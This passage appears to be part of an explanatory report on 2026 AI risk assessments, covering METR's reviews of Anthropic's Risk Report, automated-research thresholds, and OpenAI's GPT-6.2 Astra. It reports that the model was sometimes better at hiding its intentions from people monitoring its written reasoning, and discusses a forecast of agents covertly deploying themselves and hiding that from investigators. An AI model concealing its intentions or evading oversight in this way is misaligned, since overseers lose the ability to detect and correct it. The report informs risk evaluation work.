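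The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but did neither. The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists among the limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and could change suddenly as models grow. If weak capabilities are the main protection, a low risk in July is weak evidence that the risk will be low the following February.

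In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), stresses that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. People at Anthropic therefore still played a large part in building the models' successors.

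OpenAI's latest models offer similar evidence. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in some it was better at hiding its intentions from people who monitor its written reasoning. In response, OpenAI has strengthened its own security, which Cotra said could prove her forecast wrong.

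The forecast is hard to check because it is about what agents could do, so it could come true without any agent starting a deployment. A successful covert deployment also wouldn't be visible. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of AI companies in late 2026. A second assessment could show whether agents have become able to hide a deployment from an active investigation, which they couldn't do in March.
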